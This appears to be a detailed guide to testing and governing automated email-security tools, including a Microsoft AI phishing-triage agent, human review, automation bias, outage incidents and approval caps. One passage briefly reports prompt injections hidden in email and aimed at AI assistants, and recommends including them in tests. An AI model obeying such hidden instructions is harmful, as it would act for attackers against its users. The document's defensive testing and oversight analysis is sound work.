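So few attacks get past Microsoft's basic filter in the Microsoft 365 test that the add-ons' detection scores are unstable. In May, the filter stopped all 3,704 phishing messages, leaving none for the add-ons to catch. Elpha Secure caught 99% of the remaining spam and Coro caught 92%. In August, Coro came first with 96% and Elpha Secure had 94%. Virus Bulletin also gave Coro a "Phishing 100" badge in August, though only four phishing messages had got past Microsoft. Neither add-on had any false positives in either month.

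A short test is also likely to miss brief but widespread errors. AV-Comparatives (2026) makes this point about antivirus software, explaining that vendors usually notice and fix a false alarm quickly if it affects very many users. The fault that made Safe Links block Google in September lasted hours, so a 16-day test would have caught it only if it had been running at the time.

SE Labs, another independent tester, puts more emphasis on business email compromise. Its *Advanced Security Test Report* (2026) covers one product, Cisco Secure Email Threat Defense, tested in March and April. The public summary describes the attacks but gives no false-positive rate, so a buyer should look for one in the full results. SE Labs' most recent listed comparison of several email products dates from September 2024. In an earlier test of Defender, SE Labs used Microsoft's recommended settings, and Microsoft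 still suggested changes afterwards. A buyer's own settings could therefore produce different results from a published test.

Vendors' own figures often don't measure how accurate a tool's verdicts are. Microsoft's benchmark for February to April 2026 reports that Defender accounted for an average of 96.03% of the malicious messages caught after delivery when customers also used another vendor's add-on. This share doesn't show how many attacks both products missed or how many harmless messages Defender removed, and the benchmark gives no false-positive rate. AV-Comparatives says that false-alarm tests are necessary to stop vendors from optimising products solely for good test scores. Without such a test, a vendor could raise its product's detection score by making it remove more mail of every kind.

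### When to test again

An organisation should repeat the test when its mail changes, for example after it buys another company, starts trading in a new language or moves to a new payroll provider. It should also retest after a major update to the tool or a change in what the tool may remove, such as turning on AIR's similarity clusters. Improving the filter at delivery also calls for a retest, because it can lower the post-delivery tool's precision even if that tool stays the same. If a better filter halves the number of attacks in the delivered-mail example from 20 to ten, precision falls from 16% to 9%.

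Precision can rise during a wave of attacks. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports a sharp rise in phishing at the end of the third quarter of 2026. If the number of attacks in the example doubled to 40, precision would rise to 28%, then fall again when the wave ended. Testers should record the base rate during a trial so they can tell whether the tool or the mail has changed.

Attackers also change their methods, partly in response to the filters. According to VIPRE's *Cybercriminals' Key Attack Vector is 'Trust'* (2026), callback phishing, which tries to get the victim to phone the attacker, rose from 3% to 18% of phishing in the last quarter of 2025. VIPRE's *Attackers Favor Widely Trusted Platforms While Adapting to Detection Methods* (2026) reports that attackers began using fewer newly registered web addresses as scanners got better at spotting them. VIPRE sells email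 security and drew these figures from its own data, but a shift that large would make an older test much less relevant.

Some newer attacks look like ordinary business mail. Răileanu and Luca describe a fake purchase order, probably sent from a compromised Microsoft 365 account, that passed the standard sender checks. The dangerous link was inside an attached Word document. In Virus Bulletin's September edition, they found phishing messages that hid their destination behind redirects and browser checks. If a vendor adjusts its tool to catch more of these messages, the tool may also flag more genuine orders and invoices, so a retest should cover both missed attacks and false alarms.

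Hidden instructions aimed at AI assistants are another example. *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks* (Touil, 2026) reports that Microsoft caught almost 10,000 attempts in four weeks. Testers should include such attacks in the next trial, along with harmless messages that quote them, such as a security newsletter or an email between researchers.

Between full tests, staff can check a small random sample of the tool's removals every week. If the share of removals that are wrong has risen to 5%, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong removal. Weekly checks are frequent enough to catch a gradual decline in accuracy, but a faulty update could cause the tool to wrongly remove thousands of messages before the next check.

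## What human reviewers add, and what they cost

A reviewer who has to approve each removal might stop a faulty update before it removes thousands of genuine messages, but only if the reviewer notices that the tool is wrong. Bono (2025) tested this for his employer, Microsoft, in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. The trial had 167 security analysts and used an AI agent that Microsoft sells for sorting employees' phishing reports. Among analysts who saw the agent's verdict, more than half agreed when it wrongly flagged a harmless email, and almost half agreed when it wrongly cleared an attack.

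### The analyst's queue

Security teams call this sorting "triage". An analyst reviewing a reported email can look at the sender's details, the links, screenshots of the pages they open, any attachments and the tool's explanation of its verdict. If AIR has proposed removing a cluster of emails, the analyst should open the cluster too, because the reported email alone wouldn't show the paper supplier's six genuine reminders.

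Most reports of suspicious email are false alarms. *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, puts the share at more than 90% in most organisations. In Bono's random sample of 93 emails reported by Microsoft employees, 82 (88%) were harmless.

Estimates of how long each review takes vary widely. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025) repeats Microsoft's figure of up to 30 minutes. Analysts working without the agent in Bono's trial averaged about 2.3 minutes. In a testimonial on Microsoft's website, a security manager at St. Luke's University Health Network says the agent saves nearly 200 hours a month by closing "thousands" of false alarms. If that means at least 2,000, each took six minutes or less on average.

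The trial probably understates how long a review takes. Its analysts had all the evidence in one folder, earned more for working fast and had nothing to clean up afterwards. Thirty minutes looks more like the time for a hard case than an average one. An organisation with 1,000 reports a week would need about 38 hours of work at 2.3 minutes per report, or 500 hours at 30 minutes.

Queues build when nobody is on duty. Suppose an organisation gets 200 reports a day, 60 of them between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., when the security team is at home. The other 140 arrive at a steady 14 an hour. An analyst who takes five minutes per report can handle 12 an hour, so with one analyst the queue would grow from 60 at 8 a.m. to 80 by 6 p.m. Two analysts would clear it by about 2 p.m. An attack reported just after 6 p.m. would wait about 14 hours even if it were first in line.

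The order of the queue matters as much as its length. If six of the 60 overnight reports are real attacks and those six are at the front of the queue, two analysts can deal with them all by 8:15.

### An agent that closes reports

Microsoft introduced its Phishing Triage Agent in 2025 and has since renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent. It handles phishing reports, and a preview version also covers some alerts about accounts and cloud systems. Whenever an employee reports an email, the agent uses large language models to assess what the message says and what the sender wants, and it also inspects links and files. According to cristinadagamah, it typically finishes within 15 minutes.

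If the agent classifies a report as a false positive, it closes the report. If it classifies the email as malicious, Microsoft says the incident stays open for an analyst to investigate. AIR then uses the agent's verdict to search for similar messages and propose removals, which by default wait for approval. An email classified as malicious at 6:15 p.m. can therefore stay in forty mailboxes until the morning.

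When the agent closes a report, nobody reviews the decision, as with AIR's own automatic closures, and a wrong closure is a missed attack. These mistakes are easy to overlook because most closures are right. Bono says that precision of 80% and recall of 80% (the share of attacks the agent catches) are close to what Microsoft has measured internally on large random samples. Suppose 1,000 reports include 118 attacks, the same proportion as in his sample. At those rates, the agent would close 882 reports, about 24 of them attacks. More than 97% of its closures would be correct, but it would have dismissed one in five attacks.

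The agent's dashboard alone won't reveal these errors. It shows how many incidents the agent has handled, how quickly, and how many it classified as true or false alarms. An attack that the agent wrongly closed would count as a false alarm until somebody reclassified it.

An analyst who disagrees with a verdict can change it and explain why in ordinary language. If the analyst chooses to teach the agent, it stores the explanation as a lesson and applies it to similar reports, which can spread bad corrections as well as good ones. For example, an analyst might teach the agent that payment reminders from the paper supplier are legitimate. That would be true of the six real ones, but the attacker was writing from the supplier's own mailbox, so the lesson could also lead the agent to close reports of the attack. Microsoft lets users preview a lesson before saving it, and a security administrator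 can reject it later.

The agent also ignores any alert that a tuning rule has already resolved. Setup turns off the relevant built-in rules, but administrators have to find and disable their own.

Microsoft continues to build approval into its newer products. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026) describes a platform announced on 17 November 2026 that includes an "Alert Triage Agent", which may be the same agent under a third name. Customers decide which actions need approval, and their teams must approve high-impact ones.

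### How Microsoft tested the agent

Bono's subjects were outside analysts, not Microsoft staff. Each of them judged 25 emails, in one of three randomly assigned groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56) saw the emails that the agent had flagged first, along with its verdicts and reasons. Bono told them that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct.
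- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

Bono also discarded 13 responses that scored below 40%.

The emails came from the sample of 93, which expert graders had sorted into 82 harmless and 11 malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly. With only 11 malicious emails, that result doesn't rule out a high miss rate, because an agent that misses almost a quarter of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 11.

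The agent made no mistakes, so Bono created some to study how people respond to them. He changed the verdict on certain emails and attached a plausible reason for the wrong answer. Each queue contained four attacks the agent had flagged, 19 harmless emails it had cleared, one harmless email it appeared to have flagged and one attack it appeared to have cleared. One email in five was therefore malicious, and the agent's apparent precision and recall were both 80%.

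In the product, analysts don't normally see reports that the agent has closed. The aware group judged all 25 emails, so Bono calculated what would have happened if they had seen only the flagged ones. He combined the analysts' decisions on flagged emails with the agent's decisions on the rest, then applied the results to four situations.

| Malicious share of reports | Agent's precision and recall | Attacks found per analyst minute, compared with the control group |
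|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

Bono calls the first row the "corpus ground truth" and the last the "pessimistic counterfactual", but these names are misleading. The last row has the same mix of emails and the same error rate as the queues his subjects worked through. The first row applies their speed and accuracy to a situation they never faced, with fewer attacks and an agent that makes no mistakes. For a buyer who expects the agent to perform as it does in Microsoft's internal measurements, 5.0 is more relevant than 6.5.

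Even that figure mostly reflects harmless reports that analysts no longer have to read. If 11 of 93 reports are malicious and a perfect agent closes the other 82, analysts will see 8.5 times as many attacks per email, even if they are no better at recognising them. Bono used the blind group to separate the two effects, and attributes 83% of the gain in the first row to closing harmless reports and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

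The calculation also leaves out the attacks that the agent misses. An agent that closed half of all attacks as harmless would score the same as one that closed none, provided their verdicts of "malicious" were equally precise.

The aware group took about 50 minutes to go through the whole queue and the control group took 57, a difference of 11% that could easily be due to chance. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they add up only as minutes.) However, the aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email.

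### Whether the analyst improved on the agent

Bono's accuracy results compare analysts helped by the agent with analysts working alone. To decide whether to require prior approval, one needs to compare an agent whose verdicts an analyst checks with the same agent acting alone. The last column of this table gives that comparison, based on the accuracy Bono assumed for the agent. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and its best possible value is 1.

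| | Analysts alone | Agent, then analyst | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect agent: precision | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect agent: recall | 79% | 88% | 100% |
| Perfect agent: F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 80% agent: precision | 42% | 88% | 80% |
| 80% agent: recall | 79% | 70% | 80% |
| 80% agent: F1 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

In both cases the agent would have scored higher without the analyst. This is bound to happen with a perfect agent, because any disagreement with it is a mistake. With the 80% agent, the analysts removed some false positives but also released attacks that the agent had correctly flagged. Out of every 100 emails this agent flagged, 80 would be attacks and 20 would be harmless. At the trial's rates, review would release about nine of the harmless emails and about ten of the attacks.

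That exchange could still be worthwhile if wrongly removing an email costs much more than missing an attack, but it isn't worthwhile for quarantine. With the invented costs used earlier, a wrongful quarantine costs $20 and a review costs $10. A reviewer who catches 46% of wrongful quarantines, as the aware group did, saves an average of $9.20 per harmless email reviewed, which is less than the cost of the review. For a permanent deletion that costs $2,000 when wrong, the same reviewer saves an average of $920.

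The analysts working alone may look worse in the trial than they would at work. They got four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly identifying a harmless email, because missing an attack usually does more harm than a false alarm. Under those rules, calling an email malicious earned more points on average whenever the chance of an attack was above 20%, so low precision was partly a sensible response to the scoring. Points and speed both affected pay, which ranged from $35 to $85 for people who took the task seriously.

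### When the agent was wrong

Bono found that the analysts' response to a mistake depended on its direction.

| What the agent did | What the analyst did | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged an attack | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Wrongly flagged a harmless email | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Correctly cleared a harmless email | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
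| Wrongly cleared an attack | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

The last row is strong evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement. People who saw a mistaken "not malicious" verdict were almost three times as likely to miss the attack as people who saw no verdict. Bono had told them that such verdicts were right 95% of the time, and accepting one saved time, so they weren't necessarily being careless.

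The trial was too small to establish Bono's conclusion that analysts did not "rubber-stamp" the agent's malicious verdicts. Bono bases this conclusion on the differences in the first two rows, which were not statistically significant. But each analyst saw only one wrongly flagged email, so the true effect of the verdict could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points fewer wrong approvals to 25 points more. The whole study also included only five such emails.

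Why the analysts agreed matters less to anyone relying on prior approval. The control group, which saw no verdict, classified 48% of the same harmless emails as malicious because the evidence in the folder made them hard to judge. A reviewer who sees the same evidence as the tool and finds it just as confusing is a weak safeguard.

Bono also uses the results to argue against having analysts recheck closed reports, since they tend to agree with the agent. His figures can be read more favorably. Even the aware group caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had cleared. If they had reviewed everything, they would have caught about 81% of all attacks, compared with 70% when they saw only flagged emails. This would have taken more time and raised about 14 false alarms for every 100 harmless reports they reread. Rechecking every closure is probably too much work, but rechecking a sample with the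 agent's verdict hidden takes much less, and the control group caught 83% of the same attacks.

Reviewers could do worse on the job than in the trial because of alert fatigue, the loss of attention that Axelsson predicted for people who see too many false alarms. Bono's subjects had little time to develop it, because they judged 25 emails in about an hour. In the trial, one in 20 of the emails that the agent had cleared was an attack. In the example of 1,000 reports, about one in 37 of the closed reports would be an attack, and an analyst might have to read closed reports every day.

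### What Microsoft's advertised figures compare

Microsoft has used the trial in its marketing, and some of the wording has drifted a long way from the results.

| Claim | Nearest result in Bono's trial |
|---|---|
| Finds malicious emails "up to 550% faster", or 6.5 times as many | Attacks found per analyst minute, if analysts read only flagged emails and the agent makes no mistakes |
| 77% more accurate verdicts | An F1 score of 0.93 against 0.53, on the same assumptions |
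| 78% faster triage | None; the time spent on the full queue fell by 11%, which may be chance |

Microsoft's *Agents built into your workflow* (2025) uses the 550% figure, a loose but recognisable description of a rate, and cites Bono in a footnote. By March 2026, *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026) said that the agent identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than analysts working alone. This cannot be true of the total number found in the trial, because the control group found 79% of the attacks, and even a flawless agent could find only about 1.27 times as many.

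The 77% figure is a relative increase in F1, and much of it comes from precision, which rose from 42% to 100%. In Bono's model, an analyst can raise a false alarm only by agreeing with one from the agent, and he assumed the agent raised none. With an 80% agent, the gain in F1 falls to 48%, and recall is no better than the control group's.

Microsoft's promotional page for the agent gives the 78% figure beside a link to a study, but Bono's paper contains no such result. His data give a similar number if an analyst reads only the five flagged emails. At 2.8 minutes each, they would take 14 minutes instead of the control group's 57, a saving of about 75%. If Microsoft calculated its figure this way, the 78% is the time saved by not reading closed reports.

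In its announcements for the RSA security conference in March 2026, Microsoft attributed all three figures to "independent randomized controlled studies". A footnote on Microsoft's product page calls the same trial a "Microsoft internal study". The random assignment was a strength, and Bono published enough detail for readers to check his reasoning, but the study wasn't independent, because he was a Microsoft employee testing a Microsoft product.

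### Business context and accountability

Defenders of prior approval can fairly reply that the trial left out what reviewers do best. Bono's analysts were outsiders judging Microsoft's mail, so they couldn't know whether a recipient was expecting an invoice, and the task gave them no way to ask. In the paper supplier example, a call to accounts could settle whether the six reminders were genuine, which rereading them could not do.

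Organisations can give the tool some of this knowledge. Microsoft is previewing a way for its security agents to draw on an organisation's internal data, and the stored lessons serve a similar purpose. An agent could learn from a purchasing system that the supplier had an open invoice. It would have more trouble with facts that nobody has written down, such as a change of bank details that the supplier's director confirmed by phone ten minutes earlier.

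This suggests that a review is worth having when the reviewer has information the tool lacks and time to use it, because the reviewer can then correct mistakes that the tool would keep making. A reviewer who has five minutes and sees only the tool's summary is just rereading the same evidence, and the results may resemble those in the trial.

The other argument for human review is accountability. Someone affected by a wrong decision can ask the person who approved it for an explanation, which gives that person a reason to take care. But an analyst who releases an attack may have to explain a breach, while one who approves the removal of a genuine invoice may never hear about it. The safest course for the analyst is then to approve nearly every removal, which records who made the decision without improving it. An organisation can also make someone accountable without requiring prior approval,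 by naming a person to check the tool's actions afterwards and giving them the authority to change its settings.

Requests to change bank details are good candidates for review before the tool acts, because one phone call may settle the verdict. Large clusters of similar messages are also good candidates, because a single review covers many messages and may reveal an unrelated group among them. The same is true of account suspensions when the analyst can reach the owner first. A reviewer adds much less when several scanners have identified a file as malware, or when users have already reported the same newsletter a thousand times. Most reports that the agent closes don't need human review, but someone has to read a sample, because a wrong closure might otherwise go unnoticed until a password is stolen.

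### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

An organisation can test whether its own analysts behave like Bono's by slipping cases with known answers into their normal queue. Airports test screeners the same way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

The test cases should come from old reports that the team has settled beyond doubt. In some, the tester replaces the tool's verdict with a wrong one and writes a plausible reason for it, as Bono did. Others should keep the right verdict, or analysts will learn that the verdict in a test case is always wrong. Analysts should know that the team runs these tests, but not which cases are tests. The tester also has to disable any dangerous links and files, and make sure that approving a test case doesn't delete real mail or suspend a real user.

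Each case should go to some analysts with the tool's verdict and to others without it, to measure how much the verdict sways them. A team needs roughly 40 readings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Bono found for wrongly cleared attacks (46% versus 17%). At five minutes each, 80 readings take less than seven hours, which a team could spread over two months. The readings should cover at least 20 different emails, since one unusually deceptive message could otherwise decide the result.

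The tester can record the time of day and how long the analyst had been working. If analysts miss more test cases at the end of a shift than at the start, fatigue is a likely cause, and shorter turns on the queue may help more than more training. The tester should also note whether the analyst looked at anything beyond the tool's summary. Managers shouldn't use the scores to punish individuals, because analysts who fear missing a test attack can protect themselves by calling everything malicious.

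If analysts do badly only when they can see the tool's verdict, the team can hide it until they have recorded their own verdicts. If they do just as badly without it, as Bono's control group nearly did on the wrongly flagged emails, hiding it won't help. They need better evidence, such as access to purchase records or a contact in accounts they can reach by phone.

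## Setting approval rules and limiting the scale of an error

On 5 February 2026, Exchange Online began quarantining email because an updated Microsoft rule for spotting phishing links flagged ordinary links as dangerous. No analyst approved the quarantines, and Microsoft took about seven and a half days to release all the mail.

The times below are in UTC and come from IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026), which copies Microsoft's updates to customers, and from Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026).

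| Time | What Microsoft reported |
|---|---|
| 5 February, 00:26 | The fault begins (Microsoft established this time later) |
| 5 February, 17:36 | Microsoft has put the affected links on an allow list |
| 6 February, 05:04 | It expects new messages to arrive normally |
| 7 February, 02:22 | Some customers report fresh wrongful quarantines |
| 9 February, 23:34 | A fault in unblocking links is holding up the release of messages |
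| 12 February, 00:31 | The incident has stopped catching new messages, and Microsoft is releasing the old ones in stages |
| 12 February, 14:00 | Official end of the incident |

The official end may be slightly early, because an update at 16:46 that day still described a small portion of messages in quarantine.

Microsoft gave more detail in a preliminary report, which BleepingComputer covered on 18 February. According to Touil's summary of that article, the faulty rule was a heuristic that looked for general signs of phishing rather than known bad addresses. A logic error made it flag thousands of legitimate links. Further bugs in Microsoft's security signature systems delayed the rollback to the earlier version.

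IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reported that the rule caught outgoing messages as well as incoming mail, and that users couldn't open some links in Teams. Swiss IT Magazine's *Exchange verschiebt legitime Mails in Quarantäne* noted that Microsoft did not disclose how many customers were affected.

Administrators also received false alerts that users had clicked on potentially malicious links. Such a click can trigger an AIR investigation, and an organisation can let AIR delete every message that contains a malicious link. One wrong verdict could therefore block new mail, start an investigation and remove old mail. Microsoft's notices don't mention any deletions in February, but part of this sequence occurred in May 2021. MSPoweruser's *MO255463* reported that legitimate links had got into Microsoft's detection rules, which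 increased AIR investigations of messages removed by ZAP.

### The September 2025 error

Microsoft had made a similar mistake five months earlier. From 13:10 UTC on 5 September 2025, an anti-spam service wrongly flagged links contained within other links, a format many ordinary tracking and redirect links use to hold the final address. Microsoft reported that it had identified more than 6,000 affected links (*MO1148487*, 2025). Users couldn't open them in email or Teams, administrators got the same false click alerts, and some messages were quarantined.

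The recovery was again much slower than Microsoft expected. IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft 365* (2025) reproduces an update from the first evening, when Microsoft expected to fix all affected messages by 01:00. Microsoft finished the first round of unblocking overnight, then found that some links had not been unblocked. It found a separate fault preventing full recovery on 7 September and another set of affected links on 9 September. Late that night it was still "replaying" messages, or reprocessing them so that they could be delivered.

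Releasing every quarantined message at once would have been faster but dangerous, because some were real phishing. Microsoft had to separate these from the legitimate messages while correcting the system that had confused them. An organisation planning its own recovery should therefore allow several days. If a tool had soft-deleted messages at the start of the February incident, about half of the default 14-day recovery period would have passed by the time Microsoft finished.

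### Why average accuracy understates the worst day

Suppose two tools each remove an average of 200 messages a day, and 1% of their removals over a year are wrong. Each has a precision of 99% and makes 730 mistakes. The first tool's mistakes are unrelated, so it makes about two a day and would make ten or more in a day less than once in 60 years. The second tool makes all 730 in one afternoon after a faulty update.

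The difference is in how strongly the mistakes depend on one another. If a tool gives n malicious verdicts in a day and on average a share q of them is wrong, the expected number of mistakes is nq in either case. The variance, which measures how far individual days stray from that average, is

nq(1 − q)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

ρ is the correlation between mistakes in any two of the day's verdicts. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if all the verdicts are right or wrong together. With 200 verdicts and a 1% error rate, the average is two mistakes whatever the value of ρ, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1.4 mistakes when ρ is 0, 6.4 when it is 0.1, and 19.9 when it is 1.

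The harm can also grow faster than the number of mistakes. A help desk can trace two missing messages in a morning, but 730 would overwhelm it, and urgent messages would be delayed along with the rest.

A trial before launch may miss this risk. Microsoft had three widespread link errors between September 2025 and September 2026, including the one that blocked Google. If such errors start at random three times a year, a 30-day trial has about a 22% chance of including the start of one, and not every error reaches every customer.

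Warning signs can also share a source of error. In February, a quarantined message and a click alert could both come from the same wrong verdict on a link. A policy that suspends an account only after two warning signs should check that they have different sources, such as a link verdict and an unusual sign-in.

### Limits on messages and accounts

A volume cap limits the damage from a faulty rule without anyone having to predict which rule will fail. Microsoft caps AIR's automatic deletions at 10,000 messages per cluster, and larger clusters wait for approval. Ten clusters of 9,000 messages could therefore all be deleted without approval. The cap is also high for a smaller organisation. At a company with 500 employees, a cluster could include 20 messages per person and still not need approval.

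Google's *Require reviewers for bulk actions* describes an optional setting with a much lower limit than Microsoft's cap. An administrator who acts on more than 300 messages or users in Google's investigation tool must name a second administrator to confirm the action. The setting guards against accidents and misuse by staff, whereas Microsoft's cap limits automated actions. But 300 is too high for accounts, since suspending 299 users without a second administrator's approval could stop an office from working.

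An organisation therefore needs separate caps for messages and accounts, covering both single actions and the total over a period. An hourly cap limits the damage only if someone notices the fault quickly. The earliest update that IsDown copied in February came about 15 hours after the fault began. In that time, a tool limited to 500 removals an hour could wrongly remove 7,500 messages. Adding a daily cap of 1,000 would stop the tool after two hours at that rate.

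The organisation can set the first cap from its own records. If 99% of the correct removals in the past year involved fewer than 100 messages, a cap of 100 would rarely interfere with ordinary work. Removals that result from the same link or rule should count together towards the cap, even if the tool splits them into several clusters.

### When the attack is larger than the cap

A cap slows the response to the largest attacks. If 12,000 copies of a phishing email reach an organisation, AIR's proposed deletion waits for approval, whereas a deletion of 9,000 copies could proceed immediately.

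A large campaign can send only a few messages to each organisation. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated business email compromise campaign that reached more than 67,000 users in 42,000 organisations in under three hours. That is about 1.6 users per organisation, so a cap of 100 would not have delayed removal in a typical organisation. Some organisations may have had many more recipients, and other attackers concentrate on a single target.

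For those cases, the tool can remove some copies immediately and wait for approval to remove the rest. Suppose that 1.4% of the recipients of the 12,000 copies click, the rate Verizon found in simulations, and that 30% of those clicks come during the wait for approval. About 50 people would click during the wait if the tool removed nothing until then, compared with about eight if it removed 10,000 copies at once. But if the verdict were wrong, the same policy would remove 10,000 genuine messages.

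A temporary hold reduces that risk. The tool can quarantine all 12,000 copies for half an hour while an analyst opens a sample, then release them if the verdict was wrong. It could instead block the link and leave the messages readable. The hold is the better choice for business email compromise messages that contain no link.

AIR can't currently place a temporary hold by itself, because soft deletion is the only action it can take automatically. A customer who wants a hold has to use another tool or have someone on duty to start it.

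### Staged rules, automatic stops and bulk undo

Caps limit how much a faulty rule can do. Releasing the rule in stages also limits how many people it can affect. Suppose a new rule would wrongly quarantine 6,000 messages an hour across all of a vendor's customers, and the vendor takes five hours to notice. A full release would quarantine 30,000 genuine messages, while a release to 1% of customers would quarantine 300. The vendor might take longer to spot a problem in the smaller group, but even after 20 hours the rule would have quarantined 1,200 messages.

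Staging also delays protection for everyone else, which matters when attackers change their links every few hours. The vendor can run the rule on the remaining 99% of mail without letting it act, and check the messages it would have removed for signs of error. After the February incident, Microsoft said it was reviewing how it introduces link rules. Customers can't stage Microsoft's filter rules themselves, but they can ask how Microsoft does it and stage their own rules.

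An automatic stop limits the damage from a fault that other controls miss. Suppose staff normally release two wrongly removed messages an hour, at random times. A stop set at ten releases in an hour would trigger by chance about once in two and a half years. If a faulty rule removed 600 genuine messages an hour and users complained about one in 20, the ten complaints needed to trigger the stop would take at least 20 minutes to arrive, by which time the tool would have removed about 200 messages. In practice, users take longer to complain, especially at night.

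The stop should therefore also monitor how many messages the tool removes. A jump from 20 an hour to 600 is visible within minutes, before anyone has complained. A real attack can cause the same jump, so the stop shouldn't switch off protection. It can pause the rule responsible and make the tool hold new messages for review, while the tool's other rules keep running.

An organisation should practise restoring removed messages before it needs to. Microsoft's logs label AIR's automatic removals, so staff can search for them and move messages back. Google's *Take action based on search results* describes a similar tool that can return messages from a search to users' inboxes. Staff can rehearse by removing 1,000 harmless messages from test mailboxes and timing how long it takes to restore them. If that takes 40 minutes and the time grows in proportion, restoring 30,000 would take 20 hours.

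Staff should correct the wrong verdict first, or the filter may catch the messages again. They should then separate out any real attacks and restore a small batch to check that it stays in the inbox. Users shouldn't have to click anything to get their mail back. iTnews' *Phishers quick to exploit extended M365 outage* reported that, after a Microsoft 365 outage, attackers sent fake notices saying that held messages would be deleted within 24 hours unless the recipient clicked to restore them.

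### An approval table

The table below gives illustrative numbers as a starting point for an organisation with about 2,000 employees. The precision levels refer to the organisation's own measurements for each kind of action, not the tool's stated confidence. For quarantine, the levels are stricter than the cost formulas would give because the organisation is still learning how the tool behaves.

| Action | Precision | Scale | People affected | What happens first | If no reviewer answers |
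|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a file or link cluster | 95% or more | Up to 100 messages | Ordinary staff | The tool soft-deletes it; an analyst checks a sample next day | The deletion stands; automation pauses after two missed checks |
| Remove a file or link cluster | 95% or more | More than 100 messages | Ordinary staff | The tool holds it for review within 30 minutes | The hold continues; a second analyst gets the alert, then the duty manager |
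| Remove a similarity cluster | Any | Any | Ordinary staff | The tool holds it for review within 30 minutes | The same |
| Remove mail from a legal, payments or clinical mailbox | Any | Any | Staff with urgent deadlines | The tool blocks links; an analyst decides within 15 minutes | The message stays with a warning and blocked links; the duty manager gets the alert |
| Revoke sessions | 80% or more | Up to 10 accounts an hour | Anyone | The tool acts at once | The user signs in again |
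| Suspend an account | 95% or more, from two separate sources | Up to 3 accounts an hour | Ordinary staff | The tool suspends it; an analyst phones the user within 15 minutes | After an hour, a phishing-resistant sign-in and new password replace the suspension |
| Suspend an account | Any | Any | On-duty clinicians, sole administrators, incident responders | The tool revokes sessions; a named person decides on suspension | The account stays open; the named deputy gets a call |
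| Permanently delete a message | Any | Any | Anyone | Two people must approve | The message stays in quarantine |

If a case doesn't meet the precision a row requires, or an account action would exceed its cap, a person decides before the tool acts. Hourly and daily caps on messages apply to the whole table.

Under this table, the tool would hold all 21 messages in the paper supplier's cluster, and an analyst would release the six genuine reminders. If no analyst responded, releasing everything would return the 15 phishing emails to inboxes. The tool can't release only the reminders, because it has no separate malicious verdict on any of the messages. It is safer to keep all 21 on hold and find another reviewer.

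By contrast, Microsoft says that its default is to let pending actions expire after a week without approval, and the investigation then stops. An investigation can also stop because it has too many actions, for example when too many users have clicked on malicious links. The suspect messages may meanwhile stay in people's mailboxes, so leaving a request unanswered has much the same effect as rejecting it.

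*Process*, a procedure from the British charity Marie Curie, tells security staff to check pending email actions at least once a week. The actions expire after a week, so this schedule leaves no margin. If a check is a day late, proposals made in the day after the previous check will already have expired. Even if every check is on time, a phishing email may sit in a mailbox for almost a week.

Requiring too many approvals can also make reviewers less careful with each one. On Microsoft's forum, an administrator, Joachim83 (2020), complained that one suspected phishing email produced four deletion requests and another request for every link. Some of the emails were genuine messages from a shipping company. He said it was easy to approve such requests without investigating properly, while letting them expire buried the important ones. The complaint is old and describes one organisation, but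 the same trade-off applies to any approval table. If staff receive more requests than they can read, the organisation should automate more of the reversible actions or turn off the rule that produces the weakest requests.

### Widening and withdrawing permission

An organisation should approve each row of the table separately, as the tool proves reliable. After a trial without any automatic action, it might let the tool hold messages, with a person reviewing every case. It could then let the tool automatically delete small file clusters, and later link clusters. In Defender, an administrator can turn on automatic deletion separately for these two types, but each setting applies to the whole organisation, so it can't be piloted in one department.

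The organisation needs to set a condition for each step in advance. For example, it could require a successful rehearsal of undoing the action and 300 independently checked clusters with no errors, which would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 1%. Good results with file clusters are weak evidence that the tool will handle similarity clusters well, and no evidence that it will handle account suspensions well.

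An organisation should be quicker to withdraw a tool's permission to act without approval than to grant it. One that checks 60 removals a week could return the tool to prior approval if it finds three or more errors. If the true error rate is 1%, chance alone will produce that many in about 2% of weeks. If the rate has risen to 5%, the check has a 58% chance of detecting the rise in the first week and an 83% chance within two. The organisation should also withdraw permission at once after a serious loss, or when the vendor announces a fault in the verdicts the tool relies on.

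One analyst should be able to withdraw a tool's permission to act automatically, without asking anyone. Restoring it should take two people and a fresh set of checks, because there may be strong pressure to restore a convenient feature before anyone has found the cause of the problem.

### What official guidance recommends

In May 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms*. It defines security information and event management (SIEM) as software that collects and analyses logs from across a network and raises alerts. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software acts on those alerts by following "playbooks", written plans for what to do after a given event. Intelligence Community News' *NSA and partners publish SIEM and SOAR implementation guidance* lists agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan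 and several other countries among the guidance's backers.

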